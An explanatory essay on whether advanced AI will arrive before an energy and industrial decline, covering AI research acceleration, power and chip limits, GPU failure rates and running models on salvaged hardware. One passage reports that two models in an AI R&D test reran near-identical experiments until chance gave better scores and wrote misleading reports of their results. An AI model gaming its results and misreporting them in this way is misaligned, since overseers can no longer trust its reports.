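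Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) works backwards from METR's result. Doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take perhaps ten times as much research labour, because algorithms are only one source of progress and labour is only one input to algorithms. Each new improvement is harder to find than the last, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra still thinks the acceleration could compound, and a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

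*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a similar extrapolation for recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI without human help. METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more cautious and notes that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

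### What AI could and could not do by December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day. In September, OpenAI had solved another of the most famous open problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

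AI was much less impressive at inventing new ways to train AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models could match a recent human invention they had never seen, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to develop their own method.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after allowing for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and wrote misleading reports of their results. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned about the human method in training but still did not match it.

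Mathematics suits AI partly because a computer can check whether a proof is right. Training experiments are harder to check because their results are noisy, and someone has to judge whether an improvement is real. Ordinary office work is also hard to check. In November, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

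### Which comes first depends on what "transformative" means

Writers on collapse predict that AI will stall before it becomes transformative. The table lists forecasts of advanced AI and of energy decline in date order.

| Date | Forecast | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Superintelligence, if AI research keeps accelerating | Cotra, as a naive extrapolation |
| 2027–2030 | US shale gas production peaks | The firm that Heinberg relies on |
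| Before 2040 | World oil production begins a long decline | Supporters of an "energy descent" |
| Around 2041 | World oil production peaks | Nakaya and Matsushima |
| 2047 | Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Survey of AI researchers |
| By 2081 | Oil's EROI falls below 1 | Nakaya and Matsushima |
| 2116 | Even chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | The same survey |

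The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. It asked when machines could outperform humans at every task and when every occupation could be fully automated. These questions are nearly the same, because an occupation is a set of tasks, yet the median answers are 69 years apart. The median date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, conducted only a year before. These answers are too unstable to show whether advanced AI or energy decline will come first.

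Researchers answering the survey also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Collapse writers reject that assumption, so citing the 2047 date against them would assume what they dispute. The date gives them some support, because it falls after both forecasts for oil. But a decline in oil production would not stop AI immediately. If production fell by 3% a year from 2041, it would still be at 83% of its peak in 2047, and few power stations burn oil.

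"Transformative" AI usually means AI that changes the economy or society as much as the industrial revolution did, and AI has not yet done that. It has solved problems that had defeated the best human mathematicians, so the collapse writers were wrong if that counts as transformative. If the term means doubling the pace of AI research, AI may have reached that point at one company.

Change on that scale would also require many people to use AI. If a billion people each ran ten agent tasks a day, those tasks would use about 63 GW on average, which would require 105 GW of data centres running at 60% of capacity. The current limit on AI server production allows for about 30 GW of data centres a year, so manufacturers could supply that in three and a half years. Limits on energy and chips might therefore delay AI's use in office work, but they seem unlikely to prevent it until the 2040s.

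Machines that could do physical work, such as building houses, nursing patients and harvesting crops, would need enormous numbers of motors, magnets and batteries. Epoch AI's studies do not estimate whether the world could supply them. The more physical work "transformative" AI has to do, the longer it will take to arrive and the more time there will be for resource limits to stop it.

### Ways around the limits

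The most practical proposal is to split a training run between distant sites, so that no single grid has to supply all the power. The sites have to share what they have learned after every batch. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre-optic cable linking data centres across the United States, where each exchange would lose about 0.11 seconds to the travel time of light. A 300-day run could fit in

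300 days / 0.11 seconds ≈ 240 million

exchanges, enough for a run far larger than 2 × 10²⁹ calculations. Google reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, so the method already works at some scale. It gets around local shortages of power but does not reduce the total needed.

Orbital data centres would avoid the grid altogether. In a suitable orbit the Sun shines almost all the time, and Google estimates that a solar panel there could yield up to eight times as much energy as on the ground. Cooling is the main technical difficulty, because a satellite has no air or water to carry heat away and has to radiate it into space. A perfect radiator at 50°C (323 K) gives off

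5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 323⁴ ≈ 617 watts per square metre

from each side, so a 1 GW data centre would need at least 0.8 square kilometres of two-sided radiators, plus solar panels covering a larger area.

These projects are at a very early stage. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 in November 2025, but a 1 GW site uses more than a million times as much power as that chip. Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and SpaceX applied in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Free sunlight would save little money, because electricity was only about 7% of the yearly cost in the earlier data-centre example. An orbital site would also need the same scarce chips as one on the ground, and failed chips would be hard to replace.

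New nuclear plants would provide steady power, but they take a long time to build. The most recent large reactors in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost roughly $35 billion for 2.2 GW, or $16,000 per kilowatt. That is about a third of what an AI data centre costs per kilowatt, so the delay would be a bigger obstacle for AI companies than the price.

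Most of their nuclear deals therefore began with existing reactors. Amazon contracted for up to 960 MW from a working plant in Pennsylvania, which gives it a reliable supply but adds nothing to the country's total. Microsoft agreed to buy the output of an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to reopen in 2027. Google has ordered small reactors from Kairos Power totaling 500 MW by 2035, which would power the AI servers made in about one week at the current production cap of 25 GW a year.

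AI might also help people find new sources of energy. In 2022 Google DeepMind and Swiss researchers showed that an AI system could control the superheated plasma inside an experimental fusion reactor. Microsoft signed a contract in 2023 to buy 50 MW from a fusion plant that the start-up Helion hoped to open in 2028, but no fusion plant has yet supplied a grid. In 2023 DeepMind published predictions of 380,000 stable new crystals, some of which might be useful in batteries or solar panels. Materials scientists who examined a sample of them found few that were both new and useful.

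AI could speed up the design of a reactor much more than its construction, since people would still have to license the design, pour the concrete and test the finished plant. It might help sooner with solar power, because developers can build a solar farm in under two years. A cheaper panel could therefore add to the power supply within a few years of entering production.

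## Whether AI could be kept running through an industrial decline

If an industrial decline began before such projects succeeded, chip factories might close or shrink for decades, and people would have to run AI on the equipment they already had. The models would be easier to keep than the equipment. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in files that are easy to copy, and even a trillion weights fit on one large hard drive.

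Hard drives fail, but extra copies of a model protect against that. If each drive has a 5% chance of failing within a year, the chance that ten copies in different places all fail in the same year is about one in ten trillion. Secrecy is a bigger threat, because developers keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers, and those models could disappear along with the companies. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind but much more likely to survive.

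Nobody can copy a chip, a transformer or a cooling pump that way. The people who know how to repair them would also retire or find other work.

### How quickly AI chips fail

Critics of the AI boom often say that AI chips last "three years at the most" under heavy use. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces this claim to an anonymous investor's post quoting an unnamed Google employee. Google says some of its AI chips have run at full load for eight years. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2020.

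The longest detailed record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs, of which 1,127 lost contact with the rest of the machine and 3,093 had memory errors they could not correct. In total, 22% failed in nearly seven years, or roughly 4% a year after allowing for GPUs that served only part of the time. Titan held 18,688 GPUs at once, but its records cover more than 30,000, so its operators must have replaced at least 11,000, including some that had not yet failed. Without those replacements, the failure rate might have been higher.

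Heat greatly affected how long the GPUs lasted. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) found that Titan's GPUs failed most often at the top of each cabinet, farthest from the cooling unit. Even within the coolest third of the cabinet, the survival curves that Goedecke reproduces show more than 90% of the lowest GPUs still working after six years, but only a little over 60% of the highest. Those are losses of about 2% and 8% a year.

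Newer chips draw more power and may fail sooner. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* reports that a Meta study of its Llama model found a failure rate of 9% a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a much higher figure from IBM, whose AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month. If nobody repaired anything, that would add up to 22–46% a year. However, IBM's figure covers more than the chips, and some faulty parts can be repaired.

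The parts most likely to fail also change from one generation of GPUs to the next, so Titan is an imperfect guide to how today's chips will age. Memory errors caused most of the recorded failures on Titan. On Delta, a newer system with A100s and H100s, *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) found that memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU. The most fragile component was a small processor that manages the chip.

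Companies usually retire chips before they fail. Large cloud companies assume four to six years of use, according to The Chip Letter, while some critics expect two or three. Supercomputers typically serve for five to seven years (*Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*, 2025). Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that where power is scarce, a newer chip can earn several times as much per kilowatt, so the old one is not worth running. If factories stopped making new chips, owners would no longer have this reason to discard working ones.

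### How the world's stock of chips would shrink

Suppose chip production stops completely. If N chips work today and a fraction f of the survivors fails each year, the number left after t years is

N × (1 − f)^t.

Epoch AI estimated that companies had sold the equivalent of at least 15 million H100s by January 2026. Starting from 15 million:

| Years without new chips | 4% fail a year (Titan) | 9% fail a year (Meta) | 22% fail a year (IBM's low figure, no repairs) |
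|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 million | 5.8 million | 1.3 million |
| 20 | 6.6 million | 2.3 million | 120,000 |
| 30 | 4.4 million | 890,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 1.9 million | 130,000 | 80 |

At Meta's rate, the chips left after 30 years could repeat Grok 4's final training run in about 12 days, if someone could bring them together and power them. At IBM's rate, the run would take nearly three years.

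The table assumes that old chips are no more likely to fail than new ones, which is probably too optimistic over decades. Suppose instead that the risk rises steadily with age, and that 62% of chips still survive the first five years, as they do when 9% fail each year. The share left after t years would be about e^(−0.0189t²). That leaves 8,000 chips after 20 years, compared with 2.3 million in the table, and none after 30. The same problem arises with hard drives. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), which uses daily records from several hundred thousand drives, warns that models with similar short-term forecasts can imply very different long-term survival. No AI chip has been in heavy use for long enough to show which curve is right.

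Heat and current cause most of the damage to chips, so owners could make their supply of chips last longer by running them more slowly and keeping them cooler, or by leaving most of them switched off as spares. They could also take parts from broken servers.

Even a small amount of production would make a big difference. If surviving factories made the equivalent of 100,000 H100s a year and 9% of the stock failed each year, the stock would eventually level off at

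100,000 / 0.09 ≈ 1.1 million.

AI would then be scarce and expensive, but it could continue for as long as those factories did.

### Running a capable model on one machine

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters, or weights, multiplied by the bits used to store each one. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters. At 4 bits each they take up

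10¹² × 4 / 8 = 500 billion bytes, or 500 gigabytes (GB).

In practice the model needs somewhat more memory, because developers store some parts of it at higher precision. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of fast memory, so the model fits on one. Smaller models need far less. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, fits on a single 80 GB chip.

An eight-H100 server draws about 12 kilowatts, as much as ten average American homes. Solar panels rated at 60 kilowatts, with batteries for the night, could supply that if they averaged a fifth of their rated power. The server would use 288 kilowatt-hours a day. By Bahi's estimates, that is enough for about 1,900 coding-agent tasks or 850,000 short chat answers, if enough people used the server at once to keep it busy. A town could therefore run a useful AI system without a national grid, as long as it could repair the server.

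Old chips can also run large language models, but they waste a lot of electricity. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, built a system from 128 second-hand V100s, a GPU from 2018 that now sells for about $60. They also bought second-hand motherboards, processors and memory, and ran the system for a year. The weights of Meta's Llama 70B take 140 GB at 16 bits, and each V100 has only 16 GB, so they gave each GPU as little as one layer and passed the results down a chain of up to 80 GPUs.

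Used chips can be less reliable than new ones, so Cao and colleagues stress-tested the GPUs first, discarded weak ones and kept about 10% extra as spares. Even so, one year of operation is weak evidence of how reliable the GPUs would be over the following decade.

V100s emitted more than 40 times as much carbon per word fragment as current hardware when running Llama 70B, and about four times as much when running a smaller model. The main reason is that they use much more electricity, which would be a serious drawback in a society short of energy. People could still run AI this way, but they would save it for the tasks that mattered most.

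Factories without EUV machines could also keep making AI chips, as China's do, though the chips would be less efficient. TSMC made the V100 on a 12-nanometre process and the A100 on a 7-nanometre process, both without EUV lithography. Google's first AI chip, which it began using in 2015, was made on a much older 28-nanometre process. Older factories still need pure silicon, special chemicals and steady power, so a deep enough decline would close them as well.

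Simple chips may last longer than advanced ones. In a 2025 thought experiment reported by TechSpot, the programmer LaurieWired imagined that chip production stopped permanently. Electric current slowly moves the metal atoms in a chip's wires, which damages the fine wiring of advanced chips first. LaurieWired suggested that after 30 years, computing would resemble that of the 1970s or 1980s. If so, AI would be gone, because a typical personal computer of 1985 had less than a hundred-thousandth of the memory that gpt-oss-120b needs.

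*Unplanned Obsolescence*, a 2017 paper by Esther Jang and colleagues, is more hopeful about computing in a world where all electronics production has ceased. According to Spencer's Cafe's *Permacomputing Update 2021*, the paper concludes that people might keep some of today's hardware going for several generations. Then Try This' *Technology after Collapse* says that most components last less than ten years, but both claims can be true because billions of discarded devices would supply spare parts. Jang and colleagues add that repair clubs or institutions could keep the necessary skills alive. An AI accelerator would be harder to maintain than a simple computer, since few people have one and its parts are much more specialised.

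### Research on computing under scarcity

A small group of computer scientists has studied this kind of future since before the AI boom. In 2011 Raghavan and Ma, in *Networking in the Long Emergency*, asked what would happen to the internet after oil production peaked. They assumed that the economy would shrink by 1–4% a year, with partial recoveries along the way, and offered what they called "guesstimates" for 20 years after the peak:

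- Electricity would cost 5 to 20 times as much in terms of purchasing power.
- The grid would work 75–98% of the time.
- A typical household would have 1–5% of its budget left for non-essentials.

They concluded that engineers should design networks to fit a fixed energy budget, reuse old equipment, and depend less on large data centres.

The decline they expected has not come, although most of the forecasts they cited put the peak in oil production no later than 2016. Their numbers are still useful for estimating how a decline would affect AI. If the price of electricity rose twentyfold, from $0.08 to $1.60 per kilowatt-hour, a coding-agent task that uses 150 Wh would need 24 cents' worth of electricity and a short chat answer about a twentieth of a cent, which many people would still pay.

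If the grid worked only three-quarters of the time, a data centre could pause and restart, but a chip factory probably couldn't operate, because it can need a week or more to recover from one outage. In the future that Raghavan and Ma describe, people could keep using AI long after they had lost the ability to make its chips. Poverty might reduce use more than outages would, because households with so little money to spare would buy few AI subscriptions.

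In *The Energy and Emergy of the Internet*, Raghavan and Ma estimated the energy needed to build and run the internet. They called the total negligible compared with society's energy use, and found that electricity was not the network's weak point.

AI's weak point in an industrial decline is manufacturing. In *Macroscopically Sustainable Networking* (2016), Raghavan and Hasan asked how small an industrial system could be and still reproduce the internet's equipment. They called such a system an "Internet quine", after the programming term for software that prints its own source code, and noted that the whole world economy is one, though not a very compact one. They traced the equipment for one simple use, sending a message between two distant people, back to more than a dozen natural resources from many countries.

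Chip-making was the main obstacle to a smaller internet. Raghavan and Hasan found that salvaged phones, laptops and Wi-Fi equipment could provide a basic network, with radio links hundreds of kilometres long, but only until the salvaged equipment ran out. After that, people could still send messages with vacuum-tube radios, though it was unclear what sort of computers those radios could connect.

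AI has no such fallback. ENIAC, a vacuum-tube computer completed in 1945, did about 5,000 additions a second. If a chatbot response takes 10¹⁴ calculations, ENIAC would need more than 600 years to produce one, even with enough memory.

In *Collapse Informatics*, Tomlinson, Silberman and colleagues (2012) discussed collapse informatics, the study and development of technology, while resources are plentiful, for use when they are scarce. They assumed that a collapse could begin within about 50 years, that it would probably be gradual, and that infrastructure failures would be widespread and effectively permanent. They did not claim that a collapse was certain, and argued that the work would help poor or disaster-stricken regions even if one never came. A longer version, *Collapse Informatics and Practice* (Tomlinson, Blevis and colleagues, 2013), conceded that new oil production might delay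 an energy crisis until another source could take over.

They proposed "collapse-compliant systems", which are stored locally before people need them, serve a basic need, and can be repaired or adapted by their users. Their example is a copy of Wikipedia that keeps itself up to date for as long as it can. An open-weight model on a local server meets the first condition, and the blogger heliotroph, in *De-Industrial Techno-Optimism*, thinks such models could be a valuable store of knowledge for people living off the grid. But a model is harder to repair than Wikipedia, because nobody can read and correct a trillion weights the way they can an article, and further training takes more equipment than answering questions does.

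Tomlinson and colleagues also expected a "Peak ICT", after which the world's total capacity to store, process and send information would fall. They thought this peak might come months or years after peak oil, because people often give up other things, sometimes even food, before they give up communication. If people came to value AI as highly as communication, it could outlast many other uses of energy.

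This research contains more argument than testing. Nylund, Husom and Prillard (2026), in *Overview over the first decade of LIMITS*, reviewed 160 papers from the field's main workshop and found that few presented working hardware or software. More than half of the papers from 2024 and 2025 mentioned degrowth or similar ideas, but the field "talks about material reduction more than it builds for it". Cao and colleagues were mostly interested in cheap computing, but they tested AI on salvaged equipment more directly than most of this literature does.

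### Could AI outlast the industry that maintains it?

Kreps's argument against fears of a rogue AI implies that AI could not survive an industrial decline, because it needs people and a working industrial economy to keep its machines running. Raghavan and Hasan's analysis supports this. AI depends on everything their chart shows is required to make a chip, and its chips are much harder to make than a router's.

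The argument is sound for today's AI, but it doesn't establish how long that AI could be kept running. It might last only a few days if the power failed everywhere, or several decades if people kept some power stations working and the chips proved durable.

The usual reply is that AI and robots could take over the mining, manufacturing and repair. Some of this work is already automated. Rio Tinto has run driverless iron-ore trains in Western Australia since 2019. In Japan, Fanuc's robots build other robots and can work unattended for weeks. In advanced chip factories, automatic vehicles carry wafers between machines.

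These are controlled places where the same tasks repeat, and people still maintain the machines. Robots that can work in less orderly surroundings have done much less. In 2025 humanoid robots from the American company Figure loaded sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina, a much simpler job than finding and fixing a fault in a lithography machine.

Partial automation could even make AI more fragile, because robots also need chips, motors, magnets and batteries. An industry that replaced most of its workers with robots would have more parts to replace, and it could still stop if no one did the few remaining jobs that only people could do. To survive without people, AI would need a set of machines that could make all of its own parts and the power stations that run it, and no one has built anything close to that.

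AI does not need full independence to get through a decline, however, because people would still be there. Machines would only need to reduce the number of specialists required. AI models could also help replace lost expertise, for instance by guiding a mechanic through a repair that once needed the manufacturer's engineer. Raghavan and Hasan similarly suggest substituting information, which is cheap to copy, for specialised equipment.

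Robots would have to become common before the decline began, because a shrinking economy would struggle to build them. The world had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, compared with roughly 800 million people working in industry. Factories were installing about 540,000 a year. If each robot lasts 12 years (a round number, for illustration), that rate would support a permanent stock of only

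540,000 × 12 ≈ 6.5 million.

Replacing even a tenth of those workers one for one would take about 12 times as many robots. A robot that works day and night can do the work of several people, and AI may speed up the design and production of robots. But for now, the factories that supply AI depend on a very large human workforce.
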